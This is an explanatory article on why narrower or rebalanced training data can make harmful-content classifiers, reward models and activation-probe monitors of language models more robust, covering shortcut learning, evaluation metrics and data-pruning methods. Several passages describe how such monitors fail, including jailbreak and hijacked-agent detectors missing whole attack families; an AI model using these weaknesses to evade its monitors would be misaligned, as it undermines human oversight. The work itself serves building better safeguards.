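# When narrower training data yields more robust safety classifiers and monitors

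## What narrow training data means and how robustness is measured

Companies that run large language models use automatic detectors to monitor them. Some detectors classify users' requests, some grade the model's answers, and some use the numbers the model computes internally. Developers build most of them by collecting examples, giving each a label such as "harmful" or "harmless", and training a model to reproduce the labels. The detector then has to work on inputs unlike those examples, so the usual advice is to train it on more examples from more sources. But some studies have found that a smaller or more uniform training set produced a classifier that worked better on unfamiliar inputs.

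Less varied data might give a more reliable detector because extra data brings extra coincidental patterns, and a model can learn those instead of what its builders want it to detect. Whether that harm outweighs the benefits of variety depends on what the builders narrowed and how the result is measured.

### Three kinds of detector

A harmful-content classifier takes a text, such as a user's request, and decides whether it breaks a policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on one such classifier that was openly released, describes this as difficult because words about weapons, fraud or malware appear in dangerous requests and also in journalism, legal analysis and defensive security work. Users also keep finding new phrasings, and some do so to get past the classifier.

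A reward model scores answers. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Developers then train a language model to earn high scores. This training itself exposes the reward model to unfamiliar inputs, because the language model drifts toward kinds of answers that don't appear in the original comparisons.

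An activation probe is a small classifier, often a plain logistic regression, that reads a language model's activations instead of the text. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model already computes as it processes a text, so a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Training on long prompts would have cost over ten times as much, so the team trained on short ones. The existing probe designs then failed on long prompts, an ordinary kind of input that their training data lacked.

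A monitor is any classifier, probe or model that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags some of them.

### The case for variety

There are good arguments for the default belief that broader training data makes classifiers more robust. More examples average out noise, and more kinds of example leave fewer gaps. Also, a feature that happens to correlate with harm in one dataset will often be missing or reversed in another, so a rule that fits many datasets has to rely on something they share, which ought to be the harm itself.

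Anyone who argues for narrow training data has to explain the evidence that larger or more diverse training sets help. Kramár and colleagues concluded that broad generalization required both diverse training data and a better probe design. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 families to train probes that detect lies, and found that detection on agent tasks outside the training data improved as the training set grew.

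Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues had already argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that even large and varied real-world datasets usually contain many misleading regularities, and that scaling a dataset up by orders of magnitude does not remove them.

### Core features and shortcuts

Two forum posts might contain the same ethnic slur, but in one the writer uses it to attack someone, and in the other a victim reports what a stranger shouted on the bus. A policy against hate speech should remove only the attack. The core feature is the property that makes the label correct, in this case an attack on someone for belonging to a protected group. If nearly all the training posts with slurs are attacks, slurs will correlate with the label "hateful" in the training data, though they may not elsewhere. This is a spurious correlation. A classifier that learns to flag any post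 with a slur has learned a shortcut. Training often produces such shortcuts because slurs are easier to learn to recognize than attacks.

This happens in practice. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote closely matched, contrasting posts and tested several moderation systems on them. Perspective, a commercial tool from Google Jigsaw, correctly flagged 98.6% of openly dehumanising statements, such as one calling a group "scum", but correctly classified only 15.6% of posts that quoted hateful statements to denounce them. Later models do better, but *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 still wrongly marked about 9% of replies arguing against hate as hateful.

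In statistics, a "spurious" correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined an initial sample of 65 papers and found that very few used this definition. Researchers call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a human would not use it, or because using it does social harm. Failure on new data is the sense that matters for robustness. Slurs, for example, are relevant to hate speech, and any human moderator would notice them, but a rule that flags slurs fails where people quote them.

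### Four senses of "narrow"

A builder can narrow training data in at least four ways, and the studies do not all mean the same one.

The simplest way to narrow training data is to use fewer examples. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) trained a classifier to tell men from women on photographs in which a tenth of the men, and none of the women, wore eyeglasses. The classifier then did badly on women with glasses. In their experiments, a handful of the training examples with the misleading feature caused most of the problem, so they propose deleting a small part of the training set that contains those examples.

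Another way to narrow training data is to use fewer sources, where a source is the dataset, website, institution or generator that an example comes from. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained chest X-ray classifiers on images from one hospital or two, and tested them on patients from both. In 43% of the comparisons, training on both hospitals' data gave worse results for whichever group of patients the classifier handled worst.

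A builder can also reduce the irrelevant differences between positive and negative examples. The extreme form is the minimal pair, two examples that differ only in the part that changes the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to edit film reviews so that the sentiment reversed, without making unnecessary changes. One classifier trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on other originals and 55.7% on edited ones, not far above chance. When trained on both kinds, it scored 81.7% and 92.0%. *HaloGuard 1.0* applies the idea to safety by generating, for every harmful subcategory, benign counterparts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent.

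Finally, the builder can limit the detector to a narrower range of behavior. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained separate probes for different kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, and compared them with a single general probe. The Gemini probes also have a narrow target, since they are meant to detect only cyber misuse.

Evidence that one of these kinds of narrowness helps is not evidence that another does. HaloGuard's training data is broad, with 1,259,451 records in 46 languages, but its pairs keep the irrelevant differences between harmful and harmless requests small. Kaushik and colleagues got their gain by adding examples. In the X-ray study, narrowing the data in two of these senses had opposite effects. When Compton and colleagues cut the two-hospital training sets down to the size of the one-hospital sets,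 the share of comparisons in which adding the second hospital hurt rose from 43% to 51%, so the additional images had helped somewhat while the additional source did harm.

### Measuring robustness

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 forum posts. In 480 of them the writer attacks someone with a slur, and in 20 the writer attacks someone without one. Another 480 are harmless and contain no slur, and the last 20 are harmless but quote one. The rule "flag anything with a slur" classifies 960 posts correctly, so its average accuracy is 96%. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, is zero because it misclassifies every attack without a slur and every harmless post that quotes one.

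If the test posts come from the same sources as the training posts, the test is in distribution, and 96% accurately describes the rule's performance there. A support forum for victims of abuse, where each of the four kinds of post makes up a quarter of the traffic, is out of distribution, and the rule's average accuracy drops to 50%. Worst-group accuracy already showed this weakness before the move. Compton and colleagues used it for this reason, grouping patients by both hospital and diagnosis so that they could detect a model that had good average accuracy but missed the sick patients at one hospital.

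Most detectors produce a score rather than a yes-or-no answer. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the quality of these scores as the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one. If two harmful inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful input scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

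To act on scores, an operator has to choose a threshold and flag every input that scores above it. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 gives a recall of one half and no false positives. To measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate, an evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1% of harmless inputs, and then calculates the share of harmful inputs it flags.

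All of these numbers depend on where the test inputs come from. A leave-one-dataset-out test measures performance on a dataset that was not used for training. With datasets A, B and C, a researcher trains on A and B and tests on C, then repeats this leaving out B, then A. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applies this test to probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets. One probe had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset supplies both training and test examples, but 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so recognising the dataset is enough to determine the label, although the gap also appeared on datasets that mix the two.

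A dataset left out of training can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) compared question-answering datasets and found that some exposed shortcuts much better than others. TriviaQA exposed them best, but a model trained on it relied on shortcuts almost five times as much as models trained on the better training sets.

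### When harmful inputs are rare

AUROC does not depend on how common harmful requests are, and in deployment they are usually rare. If a service receives 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 harmless ones a day, any detector with a 1% false-positive rate will raise 9,990 false alarms a day.

Even with a high AUROC of 0.95, the detector would have a recall of only about 50% at this threshold if its scores for harmful and harmless requests followed two bell curves of equal width. The operator would then find 500 harmful requests among 10,490 alarms, or about one in 21.

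A classifier with the same AUROC can do much worse. This happens, for example, if 5% of the harmless requests, such as crime fiction or computer security homework, score above every harmful request and the other 95% score below every harmful request. A random harmful request still outscores a random harmless one 95% of the time. But the threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests lies inside that top 5%, above every harmful request, so recall is zero and all 9,990 alarms are false.

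The general relation involves precision, the share of alarms that are real. If π is the share of inputs that are harmful, then

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, calculated how precision depends on the attack rate for detectors of AI agents acting on an attacker's planted instructions. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At its threshold, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. Its precision was 0.076 when 2% of sessions contained attacks, or about twelve false alerts for each true one, and 0.004 when 0.1% did. The choice of harmless test cases mattered about as much. At the 2% rate, precision was 0.117 when the harmless cases were all ordinary sessions and 0.039 when they all resembled attacks (hard negatives).

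A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall, and AUROC is a poor guide to how much recall drops. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes an activation monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 that caught only 64% of its targets when false positives were limited to 5%. Small differences in AUROC can also accompany larger ones in recall. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared two kinds of probe whose AUROCs differed by 0.014 and whose recall differed by 0.079 at a 3% false-positive rate.

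The choice of data can change one measure a lot while barely changing the other. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, and redrew the reference examples that the detectors rely on. On one language model, the share of one family of jailbreaks that was detected ranged from 0% to 100% across the draws, while overall AUROC stayed fairly stable. A comparison of narrow and broad training data that reports only AUROC could miss a difference of that size.

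## Why adding data can make a classifier worse: the theory

Extra data can lead a classifier to a shortcut even if training works perfectly and finds the most accurate rule for the data.

### A worked example with two sources

Suppose a company trains a harmful-content classifier on 1,000 posts from source A, where 90% of posts are harmful, and 1,000 from source B, where 10% are. The classifier can detect the source, perhaps from formatting or slang. It can also use a content cue, such as threatening wording, that points to the correct label 85% of the time. The cue is equally reliable in both sources and for both labels, so it is independent of the source given the label.

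Because of this independence, the classifier can simply add up the two pieces of evidence as log-odds. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that a post is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless. Half of the 2,000 posts are harmful, so the log-odds start at zero. A harmful post is nine times as likely as a harmless one to come from A, so coming from A adds ln 9 = 2.20 and coming from B subtracts 2.20. The content cue adds or subtracts ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73:

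log-odds that a post is harmful = ±2.20 (source) ± 1.73 (content).

The source term is larger, so it decides the prediction whenever the two terms disagree. Counting posts gives the same answer. In source B, the cue points to harm in 85 of the 100 harmful posts, but also in 135 of the 900 harmless ones, so "harmless" is the better guess for all 220. The most accurate classifier on the pooled data therefore ignores the content.

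| Group | Posts | Accuracy if the classifier follows the source | Accuracy if it follows the content cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, source A | 900 | 100% | 85% |
| Harmless, source A | 100 | 0% | 85% |
| Harmful, source B | 100 | 0% | 85% |
| Harmless, source B | 900 | 100% | 85% |
| All posts | 2,000 | 90% | 85% |

Now suppose the company keeps only 100 posts for each combination of source and label, or 400 of the 2,000. The source no longer predicts the label, so the best classifier uses the content cue and scores 85% in every group. Adding back the other 1,600 posts would raise the best classifier's average accuracy on all 2,000 from 85% to 90% but cut its worst-group accuracy from 85% to zero.

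Dropping a whole source would not have helped. Source A alone is 90% harmful, so the best classifier for it flags every post. Collecting ten times as many posts in the same proportions would not help either, because the log-odds depend only on the proportions. But if the company could find 800 more harmful posts from B and 800 more harmless ones from A, adding them would remove the correlation between source and label as effectively as deleting posts does, without losing any data.

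Pooling also does no such harm when the content cue is more accurate than the source. If the cue is right 95% of the time, its log-odds weight is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, which is more than the source's. The best classifier on the pooled data then follows the content and scores 95% in every group. The switch from source to content happens where the two are equally accurate, here at 90%. Pooling is therefore more dangerous when the core feature is hard to detect, which may be part of why a second hospital's images so often hurt the chest X-ray classifiers.

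### Simplicity bias

The calculation assumes a classifier that weights each cue by how well it predicts the label. Neural networks also favor cues that are easy to learn, a tendency called simplicity bias.

Shah and colleagues tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) by joining pairs of images. Every example in one class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and every example in the other combined a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label, but the networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. On two artificial datasets, scrambling the simplest feature reduced AUROC to 0.5, while scrambling all the more complex features left it at 1.0. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to find networks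 that do use the photograph in the digit-and-photograph test.

A model can rely on a feature that is easy to extract even when another feature predicts the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it. In one experiment, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it more. Linear models showed little of this bias.

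The 90% crossover is therefore too optimistic for a neural network. If the source is very easy to recognize, a network may rely on it even when the content cue is right 95% of the time. A linear activation probe should be less affected by this bias, although linear classifiers learn shortcuts for other reasons.

Simplicity bias can also protect against shortcuts, if the shortcut is the more complicated rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, modeled learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The cost of a rule on N examples is

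total cost = bits needed to describe the rule + N × extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly.

Suppose a crude shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and adds 0.2 bits per example. A rule based on the core feature takes 200 bits and adds 0.1 per example. A third rule, which also identifies each example's source, takes 1,000 bits and adds 0.05 per example. The crude shortcut has the lowest total up to 1,500 examples, the core rule from there to 16,000, and the source-dependent rule after that. With these numbers, more data first makes the classifier more robust and later makes it less robust.

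Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits that also carried a misleading color and a watermark specific to their origin. The networks switched between features in the order the theory predicted. The theory gives one reason why training on fewer examples could help, but it also implies that a classifier trained on too few will rely on the crudest shortcut.

### Why large models keep their shortcuts

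Exceptions in the training data may not correct a shortcut, because a large model can fit its training data perfectly by memorizing them. In the worked example, 200 posts contradict the rule "follow the source". Once the model has memorized those posts, training on them does little to change the rule.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argued in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that training favors whichever rule leaves the fewest examples to memorize. A model that follows the source has to memorize 200 of the 2,000 posts, while one that follows the 85% content cue has to memorize 300, so training should favor the source. On the balanced set of 400 posts, training should favor the content, because following the source leaves 200 posts to memorize and following the content leaves only 60.

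Researchers trained networks of different sizes to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. They also gave the rare groups extra weight during training, a standard remedy called reweighting. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the group it did worst on. Networks large enough to fit every training example misclassified more than 60% of their worst group, even though their average accuracy was better.

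Deleting examples from the common groups worked where reweighting failed. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. If a linear model fits all its training data, reweighting doesn't change the boundary it converges to. Deletion removes examples that a model relying on the core feature would otherwise have to fit or memorize.

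Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models that can use many random inputs to memorize examples. The theorem assumes that at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples fit the shortcut, that the shortcut feature is nearly free of noise, and that the core feature is noisy. With enough random inputs, the worst-group error is very likely to be at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing. These conditions are extreme, but in simulations with 90% of examples in the majority, larger models also did worse than smaller ones on the rare groups.

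This argument depends on the core feature sometimes being wrong. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that shortcuts can persist even if the core feature is always right, and identified two reasons for this in linear classifiers.

The first explanation is geometric. A linear classifier that uses only the core feature needs larger weights to separate more examples, probably because a larger sample contains more difficult cases. Training favors small weights, and the weights can stay smaller if the classifier uses the shortcut for most examples and the core feature for the few exceptions.

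The second reason is that gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the weights, is slow to unlearn a shortcut. If a share p of the examples fit the shortcut, the first step moves the shortcut's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p is 90% and zero when p is 50%. In later steps, the shortcut's relative influence falls only about as fast as 1/ln t, where t is training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000.

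To isolate this second effect, Nagarajan and colleagues copied the examples that fit the shortcut until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The copies added no new images and left the geometry unchanged, but networks trained on the enlarged set were less robust. So a trained classifier may still use the source even above the crossover, where an ideal classifier would ignore it.

### The cost of deleting data

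Deleting data increases a classifier's variance, meaning that the classifier depends more on which examples happened to remain. An estimate from 400 posts has about 2.2 times the standard error of an estimate from 2,000. For the accuracy of the 85% content cue, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points instead of 0.8. The problem is worse for rare kinds of harm. If one post in 200 contains a particular kind, the full set has about ten examples and the reduced set about two.

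Deleting data helps if it removes more bias than it adds variance. One way to delete data is undersampling, which keeps all the examples from the smaller group and an equal number, chosen at random, from the larger one. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2022) proves that undersampling is minimax optimal under certain assumptions, meaning that its worst result over all problems that meet those assumptions is within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee.

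The theorem assumes that each input is a single number between 0 and 1, that the learner knows which group each training example belongs to, and that test examples come equally from both groups. "Nonparametric" means that the theorem does not assume a particular formula for the data. It requires only that probabilities change gradually from one input to the next. If the two groups are the two labels, and the smaller has n_min training examples, then

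worst-case excess error of any method ≥ (1/600) × n_min^(−1/3),

where excess error is the error above that of the best possible classifier. Undersampling achieves the same rate with a different constant. The size of the larger group appears in neither bound. Even with unlimited harmless posts, a classifier still has to learn which posts are common among the harmful ones, and only harmful posts can teach it that. Because of the cube root, halving the guaranteed error takes eight times as many examples from the smaller group.

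The result changes if the two groups follow the same labeling rule but contain different kinds of input. Their overlap, τ, runs from 0 for groups with no inputs in common to 1 for identical groups. The lower bound on error now depends on n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ, where n_maj is the size of the larger group. If the larger group is ten times the size of the smaller, this quantity is 2.1 × n_min at an overlap of 0.01 and 6.5 × n_min at an overlap of 0.5. Extra examples from the larger group can therefore help when the groups resemble each other, and undersampling loses that benefit.

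Chatterji and colleagues checked the first result on photographs, starting with 2,500 of cats and 500 of dogs. Adding only dog photographs raised accuracy on a balanced test by about six percentage points, while adding only cat photographs had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy. They also collected published benchmark results. On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, undersampling had a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 72.0% for the best method. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, undersampling had 68.9% and the best method had 78.0%.

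The theorem concerns the worst case, so a nine-point loss does not contradict it. A builder who knows more about how the groups differ can do better than undersampling. In the worked example, the content cue works equally well in both sources, so a method that ignored the source could learn the cue from all 2,000 posts.

Standard learning theory has trouble explaining why deleting data ever helps. With fewer examples, more classifiers fit the training data, and the usual guarantee covers the worst of them, so it can only get weaker. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) studies the one classifier that training tends to reach, whose boundary lies midway between the nearest examples of the two classes. If both classes follow bell curves, the larger class tends to reach farther from its mean. The most extreme of 10,000 examples typically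 lies about 3.9 standard deviations out, and the most extreme of 100 about 2.5. This pushes the boundary about two thirds of a standard deviation toward the smaller class, and deleting examples from the larger class until the two are balanced moves it back. If the data have sharp limits instead of tails, both classes reach about equally far and deletion makes no difference.

### When to leave out a source

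Sources can also disagree about the labels. One dataset may count insults as harmful, for example, while another counts only threats. Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2008), in *Learning from Multiple Sources*, derived a rule for deciding how many such sources to use. The builder ranks the sources by how often their labels disagree with the target's, starting with the target itself. If source i supplies n_i of the n examples in the first k sources, and ε_i is an upper limit on its rate of disagreement, then with high probability

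error ≤ best achievable error + 2 × Σ(n_i/n)ε_i + a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

The sum is the average disagreement, which grows as the builder adds more distant sources. The last term reflects variance and falls as the total number of examples grows. The rule is to choose the k that minimizes the two combined.

Suppose the last term, the variance term, is 2/√n, and the target source has 400 examples while a second source has 1,600. Adding the second source reduces the variance term from 0.100 to 0.045 but adds 1.6 times the rate at which the two sources disagree. The second source is therefore worth including only if it disagrees with the target on less than about 3.5% of inputs. If the target had only 100 examples, the limit would be about 8%. A builder with little target data can therefore benefit from sources that disagree with the target more often.

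The bound is loose, and Crammer and colleagues used smaller constants when they tested it. They simulated 30 related classification tasks with an average of eight examples each. Test error fell as they added sources and then rose again, and the bound predicted the best number of sources quite well.

The theorem assumes that all sources draw their inputs from the same distribution and differ only in their labels. This excludes the worked example, where A and B have different input distributions but could agree completely about what counts as harmful. In that case, a builder who applied the rule anyway would find zero disagreement and pool them. Two datasets that follow the same policy are therefore not necessarily safe to combine.

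### Choosing a model by its validation score

Developers usually compare models on validation data, which are examples held back from training. If the company in the worked example holds back a random sample of the pooled posts, the classifier that relies on the source will score about 90% and the one that relies on the content about 85%. The company will choose the first and conclude that 2,000 training posts are better than 400. On a new platform where the source cues are unrelated to harm, the chosen classifier would score 50% and the rejected one 85%. A larger validation set from the same sources would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

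In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues retrained the last layer of image networks on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better on familiar hospitals did worse on a new one. Several earlier studies had instead found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, which would make this problem rare.

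They found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets. On CivilComments, the trade-off was pronounced when they retrained a whole language model and minimal when they trained only a linear classifier on a frozen one. During full retraining, both accuracies peaked and then fell. The peaks usually came at different times, so stopping at the best validation score could miss the most robust version.

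Their explanation is the same as in the worked example. A feature that is predictive in training but misleading elsewhere raises in-distribution accuracy and lowers out-of-distribution accuracy. They proved this for linear regression, where adding a spurious feature reduces in-distribution error, but increases out-of-distribution error if the feature's relation to the target changes enough.

Earlier studies could have missed the pattern because of how they sampled models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all the networks together, the inverse pattern disappeared. Studies that discard every model with a lower validation score can also miss it, since the discarded models may include the most robust ones.

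Teney and colleagues could not estimate how common these reversals are. If the new data differ only slightly from the training data, the two accuracies usually rise together, as they mostly did on a dataset of hospital readmissions. Because a builder cannot know in advance which case applies, Teney and colleagues recommend tracking performance on several distributions.

### Which features are easy to learn

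The theory cannot predict which features a particular model will learn easily. Hermann and colleagues could control availability because they built the features themselves. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, which is why researchers had demonstrated simplicity bias on partly artificial data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) likewise says it is unclear what makes a feature of a natural image, such as a boat or the water behind it, easy or hard to learn.

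Attempts to measure availability directly have had limited success. The measure in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) rises when a shortcut correlates more strongly with the label, so it does not separate availability from predictivity. It can also miss a shortcut that the model learns after another one.

Networks may also rely on features that a person would not think to check. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), image networks relied on a few low-frequency components, which capture gradual changes in brightness, although the many high-frequency components predicted the label better. For text, a company can calculate the 2.20 in the worked example by counting how many posts from each source are harmful, but it has no comparable way to calculate how readily a given language model will pick up on the source.

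## Experiments that delete training examples

Researchers can find out which training examples teach a model a shortcut by deleting some examples, retraining the model, and checking whether it still relies on the misleading cue. Deleting a few of the right examples can remove most of this reliance, but deleting the wrong ones can increase it.

### Which examples teach a shortcut

Mulchandani and Kim asked whether all the training examples that contain a misleading cue contribute equally to the shortcut. To find out, they needed a measure of how hard each example is to learn. They trained a network for a few passes through the data and compared its prediction for each example with the true label:

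difficulty = ‖p − y‖

Here p lists the probabilities that the network gives to each class, y has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for the others, and the bars stand for the ordinary distance between p and y. If a classifier gives a harmful post a 95% chance of being harmful, the post's difficulty is √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.07. If it gives the post a 30% chance, the difficulty is 0.99.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. After scoring the original photographs, they drew a vertical line down the middle of 100 images from one class, which is 2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set. They trained a new network on the altered set, drew the same line on test images from a different class, and counted how many the network assigned to the first class. The network got almost all the test images wrong when the 100 training images were the hardest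 in their class, but almost none wrong when they were the easiest, even with a wider line.

With the easy images, the network relied on the line early in training but later stopped, while with the hard images its reliance stayed the same or grew. This fits the idea that training favors the rule that leaves the fewest examples to memorize, since the line reduces memorization only for images the network cannot classify from their content.

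The effect also appeared in text. Mulchandani and Kim removed every example with a negation word from MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, and then added "never" to 100 of the 57,498 pairs labeled as contradictions. They tested the model on pairs from the other classes that also contained "never". Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% without the planted word. It fell to 55.2% when "never" was added to the 100 easiest contradictions, and to 1.0% when it was added to the 100 hardest.

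### Deleting the hardest examples

These results suggest a simple method:

1. Train a network briefly on the full training set and score the difficulty of every example.
2. Delete the same share of each class, starting with the hardest examples.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The builder does not have to know what the misleading cue is or which examples contain it. If the cue is spread evenly over easy and hard examples, deleting the hardest ones will also delete the few that contribute most to the model learning the shortcut.

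Mulchandani and Kim tried this on the photographs in which some men and no women wore glasses. Using their knowledge of who wore glasses, they first deleted the hardest tenth of the men with glasses, about 1% of the training set. This greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, while deleting up to 97% of the men with glasses, starting with the easiest, did not help. Deleting the hardest examples of each class, without considering glasses, also worked. In another test, on photographs of skis and dog sleds that shared backgrounds of snow and trees, deleting a small share of the hardest examples made the network less likely to mistake dog sleds for skis.

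### Why this backfires when the cue is strong

The method assumes that an example's difficulty reflects its content. If the cue is strong, difficulty mostly reflects whether the example fits the cue.

Deleting hard examples can go wrong, as the company with two sources of posts shows. Only 100 of its 1,000 harmful posts came from source B, and its best classifier relied mainly on the source. That classifier gives a harmful post from A a 98% probability of being harmful if the content cue points to harm and 62% if it does not. For a harmful post from B, the probabilities are 38% and 2%, so every harmful post from B counts as harder than every harmful post from A. If the company deletes the hardest 10% of each class, it loses all 100 harmful posts from B and all 100 harmless posts from A, and the source then predicts the label perfectly.

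Mulchandani and Kim saw the same sorting in their data. When they made the planted line a strong cue, almost all the images with the line fell in the easier half of the training set. In the original MultiNLI data, where negation words are common in contradictions, the easiest quarter contained almost half of the examples with the cue and the hardest quarter contained only 15%.

For strong cues, they therefore used group labels, which record whether each example contains the cue, and deleted the hardest examples only from the groups with the cue. They tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird images in which most landbirds appear over land and most waterbirds over water. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.9%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.1%.

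Both results depended on group labels, so they are not evidence that a builder can remove a strong cue this way without knowing what it is. Other methods that used the same labels did about as well, scoring up to 90.3% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, Mulchandani and Kim also made the two classes equal in size, which may account for some of the gain.

### Methods that keep the hard examples

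Two earlier methods for text seem to give the opposite advice. AFLite (2020) repeatedly trains simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset and deletes the held-out examples that they most often classify correctly. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) tracks a model's confidence in the correct label during training. It found that the examples on which confidence varied most, which it calls ambiguous, contributed most to out-of-distribution accuracy.

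The apparent contradiction comes mainly from the strength of the cues. Text datasets often contain strong, widespread cues, such as negation words, so most easy examples fit the cue. Deleting those examples leaves a larger share that don't fit it. The methods also conflict less than they seem to over the hardest examples, because *Dataset Cartography* found that examples a model never learns are often mislabeled.

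Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for when the cue determines difficulty. Let α be the share of training examples that fit the cue, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious and core features. If

β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c,

then early in training every example that fits the cue has a lower expected loss than guessing would give, and every exception has a higher one, regardless of content. If 90% of the examples fit the cue, the condition holds when the cue is more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. If only 60% fit, the cue must be more than five times as strong. The proof covers a simplified model of network training, and Fazla and Hashemi treat the two strengths as unknown, so a builder cannot check the condition directly.

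They also trained networks on a tenth of the data, chosen in different ways, from four image datasets with misleading cues. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The cue correlates most strongly with the label in the colored digits, where 99.5% of examples fit it.

| Training data | Waterbirds | Colored digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
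| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Easiest 10% | 39.9% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
| Hardest 10% | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Random 10%, balanced using group labels | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| 10% chosen by Fazla and Hashemi's method | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds and the colored digits, keeping the hardest examples worked much better than choosing at random. On MetaShift and UrbanCars-B it worked much worse, and average accuracy also fell by about 20 percentage points compared with a random tenth, so the hardest examples were probably too unusual for a model to learn the task from them. Keeping the easiest examples was worse than choosing at random on all four datasets.

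### Scoring the cue and the content separately

Fazla and Hashemi's own method gives each example two difficulty scores, one for the cue and one for the content. They first train a network to rely on the cue as much as possible by giving more weight, after each pass through the data, to the examples with the lowest loss, which tend to fit the cue. They then freeze this network and train another one, adding the frozen network's log-probabilities to the new network's outputs. Because the frozen network already accounts for the cue, the new one has to learn the content.

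Each example's score is its average loss over the training of the relevant network. Earlier work had linked this average to memorization, because a network's loss tends to stay high for a long time on examples that it can only memorize.

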